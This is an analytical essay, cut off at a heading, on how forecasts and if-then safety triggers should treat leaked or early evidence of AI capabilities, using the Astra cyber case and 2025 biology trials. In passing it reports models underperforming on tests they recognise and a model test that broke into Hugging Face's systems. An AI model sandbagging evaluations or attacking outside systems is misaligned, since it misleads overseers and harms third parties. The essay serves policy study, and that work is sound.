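# How forecasts and AI policy triggers should treat early, selectively leaked evidence of AI capabilities

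## What early capability evidence is and who acts on it

Capability evidence is any observation that bears on what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, from a score on a developer's internal test to an evaluation by outside researchers. The companies that build the most advanced models see most of it first. Some of it becomes public early because an employee talks, a document leaks, or a company announces a result before releasing the product. Early evidence is usually also selected, because it reached the public through someone's choice to release it or because it was striking, while other results stayed hidden.

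Forecasters have to decide how far such news should move their estimates, and companies and governments have to decide whether it justifies a safeguard, a delay or an investigation. A recent case shows how little information they may have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The article gives no test scores, and a reader cannot tell from it how strong the models are, at which tasks, or by whose measure. Even so, a reader should probably learn something from an account based on so many sources.

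### From a training run to an independent test

Suppose engineers test a model, still in training, on 100 hacking exercises, and it completes 62. Their log records the score, along with which version of the model ran, which tools it had, how many attempts it got at each exercise, how much computing power it used, and which 38 exercises it failed. These details can matter as much as the score. For example, a model with a one-in-five chance of completing an exercise on a single attempt has about an 89% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone who hears "89%" without "in ten attempts" will greatly overestimate how reliably the model completes the exercise.

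When staff talk about test results, they leave out the test conditions. An engineer tells a colleague that the new model "does most of the hacking set", and the colleague passes it on. People also tend to repeat surprising results, so nobody mentions a biology test from the same week that showed no improvement. This selection is harder to correct than the missing detail, because a listener can ask how many attempts the model had but wouldn't know to ask about a test that nobody mentioned.

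Next, the company's writers turn the result into a draft announcement and tend to replace the number with a comparison. In the draft for Claude Mythos, which became public by mistake in March 2026, Anthropic claimed "dramatically higher scores" than its previous best model. The passages quoted in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) include no figures. If a draft like this leaks, outsiders see it without the related documents, and often only the sentences a journalist chose to print. They do not know whether the wording was final or whether later tests went worse. The company may soon make its own statement, which is valuable because someone accountable has confirmed that the model exists, but a spokesperson's adjectives do not supply the missing test conditions.

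The system card again provides figures. In it, a developer publishes the results of its pre-release tests, with basic details of how it trained the model and what the model's limits may be. The developer still chooses which tests to report and how to run them. In the second international scientific report on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know how their models did on internal evaluations and what safety problems arose during development, but leave much of this undisclosed. The card also describes the released model, which may behave differently from the version in the engineers' log.

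Verification, if it happens, comes last. People who did not make the claim test it under conditions they control. This takes time and often requires access to the model. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so outside testers may be measuring a weaker model than the one the rumor concerned. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and can underperform on tests, so even a careful team that fails to find a dangerous ability has not shown that the model lacks it.

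Some results avoid most of these problems because outsiders can check the product without access to the model. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof whether or not they trust the company. But the proof doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, or how much help it had.

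### Four routes to the public

Accidental leaks are the least strategic kind, because nobody chooses when they happen. A wrong setting in a content system is enough to cause one. The company gains nothing from the timing, though whoever finds the material gains a scoop or some professional credit. Even an accidentally leaked document should not be treated as raw data, because someone wrote it for a purpose, such as marketing, and the leak doesn't change that.

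Insiders who disclose on purpose have mixed motives. The employees in Mills's article said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some insiders think the companies should stop training new models. People with these worries have good reason to call a journalist about alarming results but not about reassuring ones, so the public can end up with a skewed sample even if they don't exaggerate.

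Other insiders want money. OpenAI fired an employee who had allegedly used confidential company information to bet on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relied on reporting by Wired. Authorities accused a Google engineer of making more than $1 million on such bets, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026), though that case concerned search data, not AI models. Such bets also disclose information, because the price jumps and other people infer that somebody knows something.

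In deliberate placement, an organization gives a chosen result to a chosen journalist, often anonymously. A developer might do this to impress investors before a funding round, and a rival or an official might do it to bring on regulation. A placed story can look identical in print to one from a worried employee, since both cite "people familiar with the matter", even though the placed story serves the organization's interest and the employee's may work against it.

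A company announcement at least has a known source. Its obvious audience is customers, recruits and investors, and Anthropic, which has gone public, now has shareholders to consider too. Even a warning that a model is too dangerous to release can work as advertising, because it implies that the model is powerful. But companies also have reasons to understate capabilities, so it isn't safe to assume that they always overstate them. If a model scores high on a dangerous skill, the company's own rules may require it to add safeguards or hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues also note that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

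Official bodies already use announcements as evidence. The draft of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was complete when OpenAI announced scores for o3, a model it had not yet released. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added an update in which he took the scores as a sign that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He acknowledged that there was no evidence yet about o3's real-world effects, and none to confirm or rule out major new risks.

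### How a piece of evidence becomes a probability

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a forecast. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an unreleased model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack by itself. A leak then appears that the forecaster would expect with 40% probability if the claim were true and 5% if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the starting odds by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8 / (8 + 9), or about 47%.

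The leak raises the forecast from 10% to about 47%, so the claim is still slightly less likely than not. A reader who forgets the starting point and treats "eight times more probable" as odds of 8 to 1 will get 89%, which is far too high. Raising the forecast from 10% to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 81. A ratio of 2 would raise it only to 18%, and a ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged. People who agree on the rule can therefore disagree widely about a leak, because they still have to estimate the ratio themselves.

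Few decision-makers do this calculation themselves. Many look instead to an aggregator, which combines many judgments into one probability. Prediction markets do this through trading. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and otherwise nothing. If the best offer to buy is $0.34 and the best offer to sell is $0.40, the site displays the midpoint, $0.37, as a 37% chance. (If the two are more than ten cents apart, it displays the last traded price.) A trader who believes the true chance is 50% can pay $0.40 for a share they expect to be worth $0.50 on average. Such purchases push the price up until buyers no longer think the shares are underpriced. The price therefore gives more weight to opinions backed by more money, and Polymarket warns that a large order may move it significantly.

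Relatively little money is bet on AI. A former technology chief of the forecasting site Metaculus, who now runs a forecasting company and so has a stake in the subject, surveyed the two biggest prediction-market sites for the magazine Asterisk (2026). The survey counted dozens of AI markets with $25 million in total volume, against $3.8 billion in markets on wars, bank failures and similar risks. Many of the AI bets are on which company will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, settles its weekly version by users' votes on a site called Arena. A price of 60% there is a forecast of how users will vote, so it may be rather weak evidence of whether a model can do something dangerous.

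Metaculus produces an averaged forecast without trading. It asks users for probabilities and publishes the median, or middle value, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Leaving the weights aside, five forecasts of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 60% have a median of 15%. If the most excited forecaster reads a leak and jumps from 60% to 95%, the median does not move. If the three lowest all jump to 40%, it rises to 40%. No single enthusiast can move the median far, whereas a wealthy one can move a thinly traded market. Forecasters stake no money and compete for accuracy rankings, medals and prizes, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains.

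Both mechanisms depend on individual errors cancelling out. Metaculus says individual biases balance out provided the whole group is not biased in the same way. A single leak that everyone reads on the same morning makes a shared bias more likely. An aggregator overreacts when its forecast moves further than the evidence justified and so tends to reverse later.

### Thresholds and triggers

Companies and governments need more than a probability because they must decide whether to act. A capability threshold is a level of ability that they set in advance. A trigger is a rule that requires a specified action once someone judges that a specified condition has been met, such as a model reaching the threshold. Developers' safety frameworks contain many such rules, called if-then commitments. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, a model reaches the "High" level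 if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the company must then have security controls and safeguards in place. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, and the company must then halt development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

OpenAI describes its capability levels in words, so people have to judge whether a test result fits them. Other developers, including xAI and Magic, tie thresholds to scores on specified tests, which leaves less room to argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold and more to argue about whether the threshold is in the right place. Some triggers don't require proof that a model has reached a threshold. Under a rule-out standard, the response applies as soon as the developer can no longer rule out that it has. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their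 tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A trigger can fire too late, or it can fire in response to a capability that the model does not have, which is a false alarm. Latency is the time between a capability's appearance and the response to it. It begins when the model acquires the ability, perhaps in the middle of a training run, and every stage from the engineers' log to the outside test adds to it. Requiring better evidence before a trigger applies generally reduces false alarms but increases latency.

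### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* named this problem the "evidence dilemma", the term policymakers now use. AI abilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so governments will often have to decide before a large body of scientific evidence exists. Early measures may prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance after a sudden leap in what models can do. The 2026 edition treats early action as somewhat riskier. In it, Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early can entrench ineffective or even harmful measures.

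The idea spread quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the passage at length in its account of the state of the science. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but holds that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms. It sorts the risks, working on some now and deferring others until more is known about the relevant capabilities.

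These documents address scarce evidence. Leaked evidence is also selected, and whoever selected it may want a particular response. There are three proposed ways to handle it. The first is to act at once, treating a credible early report as enough to trigger the response and checking it afterwards. The second is to wait for verification, leaving forecasts and triggers unchanged until independent testers have examined the claim. The third is to discount the leak and respond in steps, adjusting forecasts part of the way, starting with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, and going further only as the evidence improves.

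## The case for acting before the evidence is verified

The argument for acting at once on a credible early report is about timing, and it does not require the report to be probably true. Proof of a dangerous capability tends to arrive after the model is in use, and some of the harm may be permanent. If a safeguard has to wait for proof, the people who hold the evidence can also delay the safeguard by not producing that proof.

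### Why proof comes late

The largest study of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology, a randomized controlled trial (RCT), took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. During its eight weeks in the laboratory, companies launched four new frontier models, which are among the most advanced available. One of the study's organizers gives these figures in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

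Evaluators could once use quick written tests as early evidence that a model posed little risk. A model that did worse than biologists on questions about laboratory work was unlikely to be much use to a beginner trying to make a weapon. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. After that, evaluators could no longer use the test to rule out that o3 could guide a beginner through the work, though the score did not prove that it could.

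Waiting does little harm if a company can undo whatever it did in the meantime. A METR proposal would let companies keep releasing models between trials on that condition, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later. The condition fails once a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are published or stolen. Anyone who has them can run the model and remove its training to refuse dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies.

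Harm can also come before release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* describes how a combination of OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their tendency to refuse. Independent verification would not have protected Hugging Face, because the damage happened during a test. Verifying a claim about a strong hacking model requires running the model, so at least some precautions have to come before verification.

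The remaining argument is that developers have some control over the evidence. If a rule requires safeguards only once someone has shown that a model has a certain capability, a developer that would rather not pay for them can put them off without lying. It can schedule the hardest test for after the launch, or give outside testers a week when they asked for two months.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

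It is easier to act early if people have agreed beforehand on what they will do, which is the purpose of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes them in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He says a commitment should name a capability threshold, which he calls a "tripwire", and the safeguards that go with it. The developer should also promise to delay release or further development until those safeguards are in place.

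His example is a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet these requirements should not deploy or even keep the model.

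People who disagree about when, or whether, a capability will arrive can still agree to the same commitment, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects the capability next year thinks the commitment will soon bring in important safeguards, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive expects the commitment to require little more than the tests.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposes criteria for choosing tripwires. There should be a plausible account of how the harm would come about, and the safeguards should be hard enough to build that a developer couldn't simply add them once the risk looked real. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. Fraud is his example of a risk that may fall short, because banks would probably improve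 their defenses after the early incidents. He ends up with six candidates:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
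- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself

Karnofsky says further analysis may undermine any of these. He published them anyway because, he argues, companies are building stronger models without waiting for a thorough cost-benefit analysis, so they should not wait for one before committing to safeguards.

### From "shown to have" to "cannot rule out"

An if-then commitment still leaves open how sure anyone must be that its condition has been met. This matters because cheap tests are much better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon. Suppose also that a model with that ability would pass a written biology test 98% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, failing the test would lower the estimate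 to about 0.6%, while passing would raise it only to about 15%.

Whether the same test affects safeguards depends on the rule. If a rule requires safeguards only when the probability reaches 90%, which is roughly what "shown to have" means, neither a pass nor a fail triggers them. A rule-out standard requires safeguards unless the probability is below 1%. Under that standard, a fail clears the model and a pass triggers safeguards. Skipping the test also triggers them, because the estimate stays at 10%.

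A rule-out standard shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must establish that its model falls short of the threshold and so gains nothing by testing less or keeping quiet. Under a "shown to have" rule, whoever wants safeguards must establish the danger using evidence that the developer largely controls.

Karnofsky supports this shift by suggesting a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when tests suggest that a model is getting near the tripwire. He also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, such as having a model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model might pass these and still lack the real-world capability, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Once a model passes them, Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability and act accordingly.

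Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model forever. Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie primer that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. Companies therefore need a margin. Under the policy Anthropic describes in *Activating ASL-3 protections*, stronger safeguards apply unless the company has determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Someone at the developer decides what counts as sufficient, so the rule-out standard narrows the discretion of whoever holds the evidence but doesn't remove it.

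Anthropic has since become less confident in thresholds. When it revised its policy in February 2026, it described the difficulty as a "zone of ambiguity", according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*. It also rolled back an earlier commitment to pause training, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. This is an argument against pausing alone, and it would apply even if the evidence for a pause were perfect.

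### Astra, 7 August to 3 September 2026

Six months later OpenAI invoked a rule-out standard for Astra, a model it was still developing, at Critical, the highest level of its own framework. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if, given a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

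On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that it called preliminary. The statement included no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights, and continued the work that did. Axios reported that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

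OpenAI gave no end date for this pause. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It had also begun to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools such as code execution, and estimated that such monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

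The same post described a separate two-week pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra, while it made its research systems more secure. That pause responded to harm that had already happened, so it is not a test of acting on unverified evidence. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The reasons for that delay are mixed, because OpenAI cited both the break-in and the preliminary Astra results as reasons for slowing down.

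Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk, while OpenAI's post that day said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. This confusion is a side effect of precautionary rules that should worry their supporters, because outsiders take a company's action as a sign that it is sure of the risk, even though it acted because it was unsure.

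On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and this time it described its evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

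OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds detail on the tests most relevant to the threshold, in which OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack widely used software without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

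Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, ran its own tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days. But it made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts did use Astra to get through hardened software, perhaps because they let it run for longer or with more copies working at once (up to 64). But they describe only one browser and one operating system in detail, and the Critical threshold requires "many" systems. Outside testing therefore supports the jump in ability, but the judgment that Astra reaches Critical is still largely OpenAI's own.

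If OpenAI had waited until 1 September to act, its staff could have worked with Astra for another 25 days without the added controls. Early action therefore gained at most 25 days of added protection, and probably less, because OpenAI was already tightening security after the break-in. The confirmed rating makes the suspicion of 7 August look well founded, but it doesn't show whether the controls prevented any harm during that time.

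### The biology alarms of 2025

Before Astra, Claude Opus 4 also set off a precautionary response. Anthropic released it in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It also said that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tasks, and that some outside testers reported it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

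The response was narrow and reversible. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that watch conversations and block a small range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. It also tightened the protection of the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It said it might return to the old safeguards if further tests cleared the model. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next top model the new protections whether or not it proved to need them, partly to practice using them. The response was therefore mostly an existing plan, which the test results then supported.

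OpenAI did something similar with its High level for biology, which covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. In June 2025, as its models approached that level, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing, and it applied the rating later that year. The rating is still precautionary. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says that the model exceeds its indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests, but that laboratory studies may yet change the conclusion. In scoring one of those three tests, OpenAI assumed capability where evidence was missing. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, below the experts' 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

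The best later check on these alarms is a trial that METR's author helped run. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of the time, including Opus 4 and o3, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus.

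Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. On the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could account for the gap. People with AI also got further in the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

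This looks like a false alarm, but the trial was too small to confirm that. So few people finished it that, by the researchers' calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. At the usual 5% significance level, a null result is therefore only about 1.5 times as probable if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles the odds, and about 3.5 times as probable as it is if AI triples them. People who feared a large effect should lower their estimates, as METR's author says several experts did, but the result is only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

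*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on biology tasks done at a computer. The two studies are compatible if AI supplies the knowledge but not the skill to use it at a laboratory bench. Anthropic's threshold refers to "significant" help without giving a number, so even if a much larger trial confirmed the 1.4 estimate, people would still disagree about whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

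### Objections from the Astra case

OpenAI acted on its own tests. Its staff had the scores, knew the conditions and could run another test the next morning. A government official or forecaster who reads a leak has none of these advantages, so the Astra case can't show that a leak would have justified the same response. Supporters of acting at once can reply that a rule-out standard doesn't require outsiders to have this information. If a leak names a specific capability, the developer has the test records and should be able to answer a false claim quickly.

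I find this reply only partly convincing, since it works only for leaks that make a specific claim. Mills's article about worried employees, for example, named no task or threshold, so a developer would have nothing definite to rule out. A rule triggered by complaints that vague would apply all the time. And if any anonymous claim could shift the burden of proof, anyone could hinder a developer by making one. The case for acting early is strongest for a developer looking at its own preliminary results. A government holding a leak has a much better case for demanding to see those results than for ordering an immediate halt.

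The other objection is that we can learn almost nothing from one confirmed alarm about how often such alarms are false. Even if 95% were false, one picked at random would still be true one time in twenty, so the Astra result is compatible with a very poor record. The two biology alarms of 2025 add little, because neither has a clear outcome.

Companies don't raise the alarm over every model. Anthropic kept Sonnet 3.7 under the older safeguards and judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, did not approach the threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. These cases offer some reassurance that "cannot rule out" has not become automatic, but they don't show how often the alarm is wrong. Finding that out would require testing each model thoroughly after the alarm, which rarely happens because companies replace their models so quickly.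 OpenAI has carried its precautionary biology rating from one model to the next for more than a year, and the laboratory studies that might overturn it are still to come.

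## The case for waiting for independent verification

People who prefer to wait worry about long-running precautions like OpenAI's biology rating. They think a binding measure, such as a government order delaying a release, should rest on evidence that people other than its source can check. This argument is more persuasive for triggers than for forecasts, because a company can't get back the time it loses by missing a launch, whereas a forecaster can take back a revision the next day with little harm.

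Early claims also tend to serve whoever makes them, but if outsiders can check a claim, readers don't have to guess at the motives behind it. In 2023, a team announced that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Other laboratories made samples and soon concluded that it was not, and they didn't need to know why the team had announced it.

In the earlier example, a leak raised the probability of a dangerous hacking ability from 10% to about 47%. A trigger that fired on leaks of that quality would produce a false alarm slightly more than half the time. Suppose an independent test detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A positive result is then 18 times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't, and would raise the probability from 47% to about 94%. A negative result would lower it from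 47% to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and real tests for dangerous abilities may be much less accurate.

A trigger that often fires wrongly may also lose authority. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. A developer that has lost weeks of sales because of a rumor has good reason to fight the next order, even a justified one.

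### A prepared response for each condition

Seventeen researchers published an influential version of this view, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), in September 2024, while California's governor was considering SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced models. He later vetoed it. The researchers worry that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They hold that policymakers should pursue "highly committal policy" only if the evidence of risk meets "a high evidentiary standard". They define neither phrase, but they seem to be separating measures that restrict what companies may build or sell from measures that mainly produce information.

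Much of their document is about producing information faster rather than waiting passively for proof. They want governments to fund research on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They suggest a registry of capable models and want researchers to work out which test results and incidents developers should report, and to whom. They also call for an early-warning system "as soon as possible", combining laboratory tests with reports of real-world misuse. A later version of the proposal, described in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, includes outside testing before release, with published results and a statement of the test conditions.

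Their most practical idea is a blueprint that maps conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. One entry might pair a confirmed ability to break into hardened systems without human help with limits on who may use the model. Officials would debate the response before anyone knew whether or when the condition would arise, so the response could begin as soon as testers confirmed the condition. Without such a map, that debate would add to the delay after verification. In a 2024 commentary, the AI policy publication Transformer imagined a legislature that needs another 24 months after a model crosses a tripwire.

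According to the same commentary, the blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments. The remaining disagreement is about how much certainty to require. Unlike supporters of a rule-out standard, Bommasani and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, at least when it is a heavy one.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the proposal's milestones, including the blueprint itself, are "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when policymakers had reached them. The criticism is fair, because officials can't use a map of conditions until they agree on how to tell whether a condition holds.

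### What an independent test has to control

An outside test can settle a claim about a model only if it examines that same model. Developers keep training a model and adding safeguards until release, so evaluators need a frozen copy, a record of its exact weights, and an account of how it differs from the model behind the original claim. Otherwise, a failure to reproduce the result may only mean that the model has changed.

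The test should be held out, meaning none of its questions or answers appeared in the model's training. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench for this reason. Outside evaluators can go further by writing their own test and keeping it private, which also prevents a developer from training a model to pass it.

Evaluators also need to record the computing power they used and their elicitation, meaning everything they did to get the model's best performance, including the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Differences in these may explain why OpenAI's experts got through hardened software with Astra, but Irregular did not. Unless both teams report these details, a reader can't tell whether they reached different conclusions about the model or just tested it with different resources.

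Someone independent should choose the tasks, inspect the targets and decide when to stop. OpenAI's experts could see that the browser in their first test of Astra lacked some protections, but an outsider who received only the result could not have known this.

The most valuable requirement for selected evidence is probably that evaluators publish failures, since this restores the results that selection removed. Irregular's report on Astra would have given a very different impression if it had listed the 86 challenges the model solved and left out the 140 it didn't. However good its tests are, an evaluator can't guarantee that failures will be published if its contract lets the developer veto publication.

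### Cooperation when the threshold is in doubt

Verification might also help rival developers act together. A developer that pauses alone falls behind, so it has more reason to pause if it expects the others to follow. Economists study a similar problem with threshold public-goods games, in which members of a group pay toward a common goal and all lose money if the total falls short.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players exchanged non-binding proposals and pledges before buying. Of the 20 groups that knew this threshold, 18 avoided the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant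 difference. For another 20 groups, the experimenters drew the threshold at random from 100 to 200 after everyone had paid. Sixteen of those groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it.

Individual incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each. The tenth player can then secure the threshold by spending €6 on 15 chips, which saves that player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the chip is worth €0.20 to someone who may have to pay €1 for it. It is worth €2 to the group, but each player does better by leaving the purchase to somebody else.

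By the same calculation, an expensive chip pays off for the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided it. The share of players who bought as many chips as they had pledged fell from 98% with a known threshold to 18% with a range of 100 to 200.

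Later experiments suggest that cooperation does not always collapse. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play in groups of five over ten rounds, so players could see what the others were contributing. With a demanding threshold, the share of groups that contributed enough to reach its expected value fell from 64% to 28% under uncertainty. With an easier one, the share fell only from 100% to 80%, and contributions did not differ significantly.

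The same researchers had already tried giving players better information halfway through. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) found that a warning narrowing the threshold's possible range to within 10% of its expected value increased cooperation, though not reliably. A warning that narrowed it to within 30% did not help.

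Mengesha applies these results to AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Neither paper tests the idea on AI developers. Mengesha also says that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold is a cause of collapse, which is not what Barrett and Dannenberg found.

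The analogy has a bigger gap, because nobody in these games disputed how much the group had paid, and players were unsure only where the danger began. An independent test of an AI model helps establish how capable the model is, but not whether the threshold is in the right place. Developers have one advantage over climate negotiators, because they can agree on an exact test and score even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. But crossing an agreed line brings no automatic loss, so someone would have to enforce the limit. Barrett and Dannenberg also look to enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protected the ozone layer, because they doubt that scientists can locate climate thresholds precisely enough in time. Verification could make such enforcement easier to defend, but the experiments give little reason to think it would produce cooperation by itself.

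### Where experts agree and divide

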